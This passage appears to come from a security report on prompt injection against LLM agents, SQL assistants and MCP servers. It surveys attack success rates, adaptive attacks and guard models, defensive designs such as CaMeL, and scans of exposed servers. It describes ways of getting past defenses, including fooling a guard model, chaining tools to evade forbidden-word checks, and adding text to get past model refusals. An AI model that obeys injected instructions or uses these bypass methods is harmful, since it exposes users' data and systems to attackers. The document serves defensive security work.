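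A login requirement must have no automatic exemptions. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that IBM disclosed in October 2026 in Langflow, the agent-building tool that the Lisbon researchers had considered. By default, Langflow logged users in automatically and gave an administrator's session to anyone who sent a request to the right address. An earlier fix had made these sessions expire sooner, but Langflow still gave them to strangers.

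Allow-listing programs is harder than it looks. The program in AutoGen's example, `npx`, downloads and runs other programs, so a list that permits `npx` with any arguments permits almost anything. The list should contain complete commands, and the caller should choose one by name:

```python
SERVERS = {
    "browser": ["/opt/mcp/browser-server"],
    "tickets": ["/opt/mcp/ticket-server", "--read-only"],
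}

def start_server(name):
    if name not in SERVERS:
        raise ValueError("unknown server")
    return subprocess.Popen(SERVERS[name])
```

This code also starts the program directly instead of going through a command shell, which would interpret separators. For the AWS server, which needs some values from the model, the developer could offer a function such as `list_buckets` and build the command in code. Any text from the model would then be passed as a single argument, and a separator inside it would have no special meaning. Least privilege still matters for the AWS account, because a well-formed AWS command can delete a company's data.

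Microsoft's last recommendation is to keep the browsing agent apart from the developer, under a different user account or in a container or virtual machine. A separate account stops the agent from reading the developer's files, including the one with the login token. But all the accounts on a computer normally share one loopback address, so the agent could still have connected to AutoGen Studio, which would have started the attacker's program with the developer's permissions. A virtual machine, or a container that does not share the laptop's network, blocks that connection. If AutoGen Studio runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent, AutoJack still works, but the attacker's program can access only what is in that virtual machine.

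## Relying on the model to refuse or a filter to catch the attack

Database roles, path checks and logins for internal services limit the damage after an attacker has fooled the model. A developer who expects the model to refuse harmful instructions, or a filter to catch them first, may see no reason to build these protections. That expectation is more reasonable than it was in 2023, because current models refuse most attacks.

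### The case for trusting a current model

The Lisbon researchers' chatbot deleted a table whenever they worded the request the right way. In TicketOracle, three years later, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attack. Companies now train models to resist such attacks by rewarding them for following the developer's rules when a user's message or a tool's result contradicts those rules. They also generate new attacks during training.

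Developers publish the results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that accompany their models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else in its tests of agent safety. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights the most impressive result, that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts had a success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

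OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for a related model, which withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the same gap in an earlier model, with attacks succeeding more often when they came through tools and outside content. A developer whose assistant reads support tickets or web pages should therefore look at the score for indirect attacks.

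For some assistants, the model's judgement is also hard to replace. An assistant that answers email has to read strangers' messages, search private correspondence and send replies, so it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Database permissions can't be set to allow helpful replies but block those that give away a secret. Companies also employ people who sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, and accept that risk because the work is useful.

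These are good reasons to choose a resistant model, but not to use it in place of a permission check. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### The same model in different settings

Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful example because Anthropic published its results broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The table gives the figures VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card. In the second setting, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and could reason at length before acting.

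| Setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | No | 0% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

A company that saw only the first row might conclude that the model was immune, but it would probably not give the model access to a customer's account after seeing the third. Although the safeguards helped, a persistent attacker still got through more than half the time.

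In the table, repeated attempts more than quadruple the attack success rate, from 17.8% after one attempt to 79% after 200. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would reach 79% after only eight. Attempts in the same scenario are evidently related, since attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others.

### What zero successes can establish

Ten failed attacks, as in TicketOracle's trials against Opus 4.6, leave a lot of room for a later success. Suppose that an attack really works 26% of the time. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Ten failures are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 26%. For any number of attempts *n* without a success, the limit is:

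1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 200 failures, as in the coding test, the limit falls to about 1.5%. For the 129 browser scenarios, it is about 2.3% if they are a fair sample of the scenarios the agent will meet.

TicketOracle's ten trials are weaker evidence than the formula assumes. They all used the same prompt and were not independent, because they shared one conversation. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also did not refine their prompts against the models that resisted, because they wanted to study the application, not invent new ways to manipulate models.

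More trials of the same prompt would narrow the range for that prompt but provide no information about untried prompts. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Attackers who learn from each refusal

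A fixed test checks whether a defense stops a list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker knows about the defense and changes the attack until it works. For example, the attacker might file a support ticket, see what the assistant does with it, reword the part that failed and file another. A program can do this much faster by generating many versions, scoring how close each comes to success and repeating the process with variations of the best ones.

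In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some add instructions or markers to the prompt, much as Supabase's wrapper does. Others train the model to resist attacks or put a filter in front of it. The researchers attacked them with automated search, reinforcement learning, methods that use the model's internal calculations, and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

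The study is strong evidence against trusting a defense because it passed a fixed test, but weaker evidence about what a particular criminal could do. Some of the automated methods need access to a model's internals or a great many attempts, and an attacker who files support tickets usually has neither. He may not even see the assistant's reply. But he can often buy the same assistant, practise on his own account for as long as he likes, and send the victim only the attack that worked.

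Model developers have since made adaptive attacks part of their own testing. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work, and allowed it 100 attempts in each test environment. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

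A fivefold improvement under this kind of attack is real progress, but how safe 0.41% is depends on what it measures. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, an attacker would be unlikely to succeed. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. A company comparing models should find out which of these a percentage measures before relying on it.

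### LangShield's guard model

A developer can add a second model to look for attacks instead of relying on one model to resist them. In LangShield, the chatbot writes a query, the framework runs it, and a guard model checks the result before the chatbot reads it. If the guard finds a hidden instruction, it stops the process. Pedro and colleagues report that in tests the guard caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts and took an average of 0.43 seconds per check.

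That is an impressive detection rate, and it leaves about five prompts that got through. If every new attempt had the same independent chance of a miss, 5 in 1,120, then the chance of at least one miss in 200 attempts would be:

1 − (1,115 / 1,120)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59

An attacker would have a 59% chance of getting something past the guard, although the chatbot's own model might still refuse it. Real attempts are not independent, as the figures for Opus 4.6 show, and this can help either the defender or the attacker. A guard that detects the attacker's general approach may catch all 200 versions, but an attacker who finds one wording that the guard misses can keep using it on every site with the same guard.

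The detection rate also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a guard checks 100,000 query results a day, ten of which contain an attack, and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would face about 1,000 false alarms for ten real attacks. They would probably soon make the guard less sensitive or ignore its warnings, and the system would then catch fewer attacks than it did in the test.

The guard reads the result after the database has run the query. That is the right point to look for an instruction in a job posting or a support ticket, but it is too late to prevent a deletion that an attacker requests in the chat. LangShield has a query filter for those requests.

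Pedro and colleagues also mention DataSentinel, a detector that its developers trained against an adapting attacker so that it would stay reliable when attackers change their prompts. It was one of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues bypassed. Training against one attacker covers only the strategies that attacker finds, and a different attacker may find others.

### Why a second model can be fooled too

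Because the guard is a language model, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection, and an attacker can write text that manipulates both models. For instance, a support ticket might claim that the next passage is a harmless sample for training staff. Using a guard model with different training makes the attack harder, since the same tricks may not work on both models, but the guard still can't reliably separate instructions from data.

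A model that reviews queries before they run faces a further difficulty. Suppose that the shop's chatbot has written this query:

`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE city = 'Lyon';`

An attacker has little room to influence a reviewer that sees only the query, but that reviewer can't tell whether the requested addresses are for a newsletter or a thief. If the reviewer also sees the conversation so that it can judge the purpose, it reads whatever the attacker wrote there, which may include a false claim that the marketing department approved the list.

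A model can only guess from the text who is asking and what that person is allowed to see. Ordinary code can look up both, because the application already has them in the login session and the permission tables.

A second model is still useful for catching problems that permission tables don't cover. It can detect that a query joins the wrong tables, that a reply to one customer discusses another, or that an assistant asked for a sales figure has started reading personnel files. It can also stop clumsy attacks, which are probably the majority, and alert staff to someone who keeps trying. The safe arrangement is to let it block actions but never authorise them. Then, if an attacker gets past it, the application is no worse off than it would be without a guard, provided that nobody has widened the chatbot's permissions because of the guard. Pedro and colleagues, who built the guard, conclude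 that controls outside the model, such as privilege boundaries, remain necessary even with better training.

### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They do this by restricting the application, so they don't require the model to recognise an attack.

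Suppose the shop's manager asks the assistant to summarise today's complaints and email the summary to Maria in the warehouse. One complaint contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address.

With a fixed action plan, the model decides on all the steps before it reads any complaint:

1. Fetch today's complaints.
2. Summarise them.
3. Send the summary to Maria.

Ordinary code then carries out these steps and no others. The complaint arrives after the model has finished planning, so it can't add a step that fetches the customer list or change the recipient. It can still affect the summary, so Maria may read that there were no complaints today. The protection also depends on which details the plan leaves for the complaints to supply. If the manager had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address each complaint gives, the attacker could choose the recipient.

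Another design separates the part that reads from the part that acts. Willison proposed a version with two models in 2023. A reader model processes the complaints and has no tools. A planner model has the tools and never sees the complaints:

```
complaints --> reader (no tools) --> category: late, damaged, other
                                 --> summary (sealed)

manager -----> planner (tools) ----> send(summary, Maria)
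```

The reader returns a category and a summary. The category has to be one of three words, and code rejects anything else, so an attacker can at most cause a wrong choice among them. The summary could contain an instruction, so the application stores it under the name `summary`. The planner can use that name in a tool call, and the application inserts the text only when it sends the email. In the discussion of the Supabase attack, a developer objected that even a user name can carry an instruction to the second model. This design answers that objection because the second model would receive a label instead of the user name.

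CaMeL, the design that Supabase suggests, takes this further. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The planner turns the user's request into a short program, and a special interpreter runs it, recording where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against rules that the developer has written in code.

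If the manager's request does require an address from a complaint, the two-model design would send the email to whatever address the reader model found. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from a stranger and that the attachment contains customer data, and a rule can forbid that combination whether or not the complaint looks suspicious.

### What the restrictions cost

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks such as handling email, booking travel and making bank payments. An unprotected agent completed 84% of the tasks, while an agent using CaMeL completed 77% with the security guarantee in place. CaMeL also used a little under three times as much text in its exchanges with the model, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

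That seems a small sacrifice for a company whose assistant can make payments, but the average doesn't show which tasks fail. The restrictions cause the most trouble when the next step depends on what a text contains, as in "read this email from the supplier and do what it asks". The steps can't be planned in advance, and a planner that never reads the email can't choose them. The user wants the assistant to take instructions from an outsider, and no design can allow all of those instructions and still block the harmful ones. The developer has to decide which actions a supplier's email should be allowed to trigger.

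The benchmark also doesn't measure the work of writing CaMeL's rules and keeping them up to date. A company with three tools can do this in an afternoon, but one with 300 may spend more time on the rules than on the rest of the project.

Permission checks in each tool are simpler, and they work with any of these designs or with none. For refunds, the shop could write:

```python
def refund(order_id, amount, session):
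    order = find_order(order_id, session.customer_id)
    if order is None:
        raise ValueError("not this customer's order")
    if not 0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded:
        raise ValueError("amount not allowed")
    if order.refunded + amount > 50:
        return ask_staff(order, amount)
    return pay_back(order, amount)
```

The model chooses which order to refund and how much. The application takes the customer's number from the login, and `pay_back` returns the money only to the card that paid. A customer who talks the model into an undeserved refund can get back up to $50 of what he paid for each order, and only on his own orders. The $50 limit applies to the total refunded for each order, because otherwise he could avoid the review by asking for ten refunds of $50.

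This check makes honest customers with larger claims wait for a member of staff, and the company has to decide how much it is willing to lose on smaller ones. It can set that amount without knowing how often attacks on the model succeed, so the amount is a more dependable basis for a budget than a score from a system card.

### Asking a person

Human approval, which many developers see as the final safeguard, can also fail. In the refund function, `ask_staff` passes the decision to a person. The developer in Snyk's attack on the AWS tool server also had to approve the command, and she clicked "yes" because it began as she expected.

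Her mistake was ordinary. Suppose an assistant asks its user for approval 40 times a day. Over 250 working days, she sees 10,000 requests, of which perhaps one is an attack. She has learned from experience that "yes" is the right answer, and reading each request carefully would take longer than doing some of the tasks herself.

People pay more attention to each approval request when there are fewer of them, so the application should handle whatever it can without asking. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a sandbox for its coding assistant, Claude Code, reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. The sandbox restricts which files and network addresses the assistant can reach, and actions inside those limits need no approval. In the shop, the $50 threshold also reduces requests, so staff see a few large refunds a day instead of every small one.

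The reviewer also needs trustworthy information. If the model describes its own proposed action, an attacker who controls the model can write a description that persuades the reviewer. `ask_staff` should take the order, the customer's name and the amount from the database, and show the values that the tool will use. For an email, it should show the full recipient address and the attachments. If a request is too long to fit on the screen, the application should refuse it or split it up.

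Some decisions shouldn't depend on a person's approval, however well the application presents them. A support clerk can compare a refund with an order, but she probably can't tell whether a 30-line SQL query reads a table it shouldn't, whereas a database role can block that read. Approval must also come before the action takes effect. In Cursor, a program had already started by the time the user rejected the change. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, so a request that needs approval should wait until morning or fail.

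## How common these mistakes are and how often they are attacked

All of these controls take time or reduce convenience, so a company deciding which to build first will want to know how likely an attack is. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports exploitable flaws in 14 of 20 popular agents, but that figure doesn't measure how many companies that use agents have been broken into. A flaw in published code does harm only if someone installs the program and connects it to something valuable, and an attacker can get text to it and thinks the effort worthwhile. The numbers of flaws, exposed systems and successful attacks can therefore differ enormously. The number of flaws also doesn't show what developers believe, because a check can be missing for different reasons.

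### Flaws in popular agents and frameworks

Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for terms such as "AI Agent", sorted the results by stars and kept 20 projects that had more than 1,000 stars and offered a web service. The sample therefore represents popular programs that outsiders can often reach rather than agents in general.

They tested the agents by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically generated inputs until one causes a fault. Their tool, AgentFuzz, finds the dangerous functions in an agent's code, such as those that run Python or send SQL. A model then writes ordinary requests that should make the agent call one of them. AgentFuzz runs each request, measures how close the program came to the function, and rewords the most promising requests. If a request reaches the function, AgentFuzz inserts harmless code into the request and checks whether that code reaches the function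 intact.

The 20 agents called dangerous functions in 828 places, and AgentFuzz got its test code into 34 of them. The researchers then substituted harmful code, and all 34 attacks worked. One flaw was in a search tool that was supposed to check users' permissions but ran part of the search text as Python, much like Semantic Kernel's hotel filter. For 14 of the attacks, the researchers had to add text to get past the developer's instructions or the model's refusals. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, so a current model might stop some of those 14, but the other 20 attacks worked without the added text.

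To estimate how many flaws AgentFuzz had missed, Liu and colleagues inspected 83 of the places it had not flagged. In 78 of them, an outsider could not influence the value. Strict checks protected four more, and the last was a real flaw. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws in all, though a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

A flaw in a framework can affect every application that uses the faulty component. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* used the program LLMSmith to search frameworks for chains of function calls that end in running code. The researchers then tried to exploit these chains with prompts. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the researchers reported 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, and 11 of the flaws received CVEs. In an earlier version of the work, summarised in *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy*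 (2023), 17 of 51 tested applications were vulnerable, 16 of them to remote code execution.

Testing with prompts matters because a chain of function calls is poor evidence of a vulnerability by itself. When Liu and colleagues ran LLMSmith on their 20 agents, it reported 342 chains, but only ten were real vulnerabilities. In many of the others, an outsider could not control the value, or the developer had added a check that LLMSmith did not detect.

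### Counting flaws in MCP servers

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. A model generated possible attacks, and ordinary code discarded those that did not fit the program's structure, leaving 27,123 reports. The researchers manually tried to reproduce 150 reports from 100 servers in a sandbox and confirmed 124 (83%).

The sample behind that 83% may not be typical, because the researchers checked an average of 1.5 reports per server, while the whole collection averaged 2.7. Applying the 83% to all the reports would give about 22,400 flaws, but that total is uncertain for the same reason. Many MCP servers also run only on their owner's laptop. A tool that runs any command there is dangerous mainly if a stranger's text can reach the model, as it did in the attack on the AWS tool server.

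About 31% of the reports involved a combination of tools. For example, a server may have an `execute_command` tool that rejects commands containing forbidden words, and a `write_file` tool. An attacker can use `write_file` to save a script that contains a forbidden command, then run it with `execute_command`. The forbidden-word check covers only the command that runs the script, not the script's contents. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 such combinations, and they could not cause the same damage with the final tool alone in any of them. A developer who tests each tool separately could miss all 19. Allowing only a fixed list of complete commands would stop the attack in the example, because running a newly written script would not be on the list.

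Other researchers found far fewer flaws per server. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports 67 servers with previously unknown flaws, all of which received CVEs. According to Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026), that scan covered 39,884 repositories, so it found about one vulnerable server per 600 repositories. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports suspect data paths in 75 repositories, but developers had confirmed only seven vulnerabilities when the paper appeared.

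| Study | Code examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20 popular agents with web services | 34 exploitable flaws in 14 agents |
| Zha and colleagues | 100 MCP servers from a collection of 10,121 | 124 of 150 reports confirmed in a sandbox |
| *VIPER-MCP* | 39,884 repositories | 67 servers with new flaws |
| He and colleagues | 75 repositories with suspect data paths | 7 flaws confirmed by developers |

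These results are compatible because the researchers counted different things. Researchers can run a sandbox test on their own, but they need the developer to reply before a flaw is confirmed. Padilla found that some maintainers fixed a flaw within a day, while others did not reply for weeks or had abandoned code that was still running on public servers.

Automatic security scores vary even more. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky. The researchers concluded that the scanners' signals were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. A company can therefore treat such a score as a reason to read the code, but scores alone don't support claims about "most servers".

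Public vulnerability records have the opposite weakness, since they include only what someone has found and reported. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 CVE records and kept only the 24 that concerned MCP, mostly command injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and remote code execution. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 35 relevant CVEs, then raised its total to 53 vulnerabilities by searching the security notices and bug reports of 100 projects. The VIPER-MCP scan alone found more vulnerable servers than that.

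Large organisations make these mistakes too. Akamai, a web security and content delivery company, found flaws including SQL injection and missing authentication in MCP servers for the databases Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's account that those four organisations and the database company Weaviate had the same server-side request forgery flaw in their MCP servers.

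### Servers that answer strangers

On 28 April 2026, internet scans by the monitoring company Censys showed 12,520 MCP services that listed their tools without requiring a login. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* classes 1,056 of them as offering database queries, and many of these advertised a tool that runs any SQL. About 90 servers had a tool with a name such as `run_command`.

Censys did not run any of the tools, so it does not know how many work. Some servers may list their tools to anyone but require a token to use them, and others may be unfinished projects with no data. One server appeared to offer a company's live database settings and API keys, but Censys thinks it was probably a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers do.

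Two other studies estimated what share of servers is open, with different definitions.

| Scan | Servers found | Open servers | Meaning of "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, April 2026 | 12,520 | All, because the scan counted no others | Lists its tools without a login |
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* | 7,973 | 3,233 (41%) | Exposes its tools without authentication |
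| Padilla, 21 July 2026 | 464 | 106 (23%) | Lets anyone call a tool directly |

Padilla's headline figure is much higher, with 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacking OAuth, a standard way for users to grant an application limited access to their accounts. Servers that required an API key or another token also counted as lacking OAuth, so the figure is not the share of servers with no login. The tests also left out servers that rejected unknown clients at first contact, which probably raised the percentage. In the larger scan by Zhou and colleagues, about 70% lacked OAuth.

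Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one, which a real company had meant for internal use, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. If one in a hundred open servers were like this, the 3,233 would include about 32 such leaks.

Servers that require a login can also be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each server handled it. They excluded servers they could not test, so the result may not hold for all 2,428 OAuth servers in the scan.

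Padilla's scan went further than the others by calling tools on live servers, and Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers. The evidence for some of them is indirect. In one case, a request for a cloud metadata service took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, and Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service and its credentials. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a failed connection can also take that long.

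Such counts go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. The total is also growing. Censys had more than 21,000 MCP servers in its data by 6 May. Geller reports in *The most vulnerable AI products are also some of the most commonly exposed online* that Censys's count of internet addresses with AI services of any kind rose from 183,000 in October 2025 to 294,000 in early 2026, although some of these may require a login.

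Internet scans cannot count the servers on developers' laptops or inside company networks. They also cannot detect an assistant like the one in the Supabase demonstration, which logged in correctly and then followed a stranger's instructions.

### What developers believe

The evidence about developers' beliefs is thinner and comes mainly from code and incidents rather than from asking developers. Liu and colleagues noticed that agent developers often wrote safety rules in the prompt where a check in code would have worked. The prompt for Microsoft's TaskWeaver included the line "Planner must reject the User's request if it contains potential security risks", which suggests that whoever wrote it expected the model to follow it.

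Other cases are harder to interpret. BiSheng's developers allowed only certain numbers as input to one function that runs code, but AgentFuzz found seven flaws elsewhere in this agent, which was also among the 20. The developers evidently knew that model output could be dangerous, so they may have overlooked the other routes or run out of time.

Some developers may not have made any assumption. MCP's first specification, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers, because the protocol began as a way to connect programs on one machine. Padilla says the standard set-up command still produces a network server without a login. A developer who follows the instructions and sees the server working may never think about who else can reach it. Making the server refuse connections by default until someone sets up a login would probably help this developer more than explaining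 prompt injection.

### Attacks in real use

Researchers carried out most of the well-documented attacks on real systems. For instance, a security company broke into Lilli, a live system, without using prompt injection. Supabase knew of no customer data leaked through MCP as of September 2025, and Microsoft reported no real attacks that used AutoJack.

Attackers seem to be interested in these backends. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors suspicious internet traffic, advises companies to search their logs for attempts to open an MCP connection. If a company has no MCP server, such an attempt means that somebody is looking for one. That person may be a criminal or a researcher, since Censys, Padilla, and Zhou and colleagues all sent similar requests. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect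 injection. This suggests that they expect to profit from it, but does not establish how often they succeed.

Pedro and colleagues suggest that public reports of databases destroyed through prompt-to-SQL injection are rare because disclosure is limited and these systems are new. If companies are keeping quiet, many attacks may already have happened, but if the main reason is that the systems are new, there may have been few so far.

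The number of public reports is not enough to establish how often attackers exploit these mistakes. Suppose attackers steal data through prompt injection 200 times in a year. If companies notice a quarter of the thefts, trace half of those to a prompt, and publish one in five of the traced cases, the public hears of five. The public would also hear of five if there were only ten thefts and companies traced them all and published half.

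Data theft by prompt injection is more likely to go unreported than destruction. A company notices a deleted table when its application stops working, but a copied table is still there. The query that copied it came from the application's own account, so the database log may look normal, and a later breach notice may not mention the assistant. Criminals also usually gain more by stealing data than by deleting it. Destruction by prompt injection is therefore probably rare in fact as well as in public reports, but we can infer little from the rarity of these reports about how common theft is.

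Attackers also have easier options than tricking a model. Somebody who wants to damage a database can look for one of the servers that run SQL for anyone. Cost is unlikely to deter attackers who do want to target agents, since AgentFuzz needed at most $6.90 of model use per agent and found a flaw about every two hours. If prompt injection becomes more profitable than the alternatives, attacks could increase quickly.
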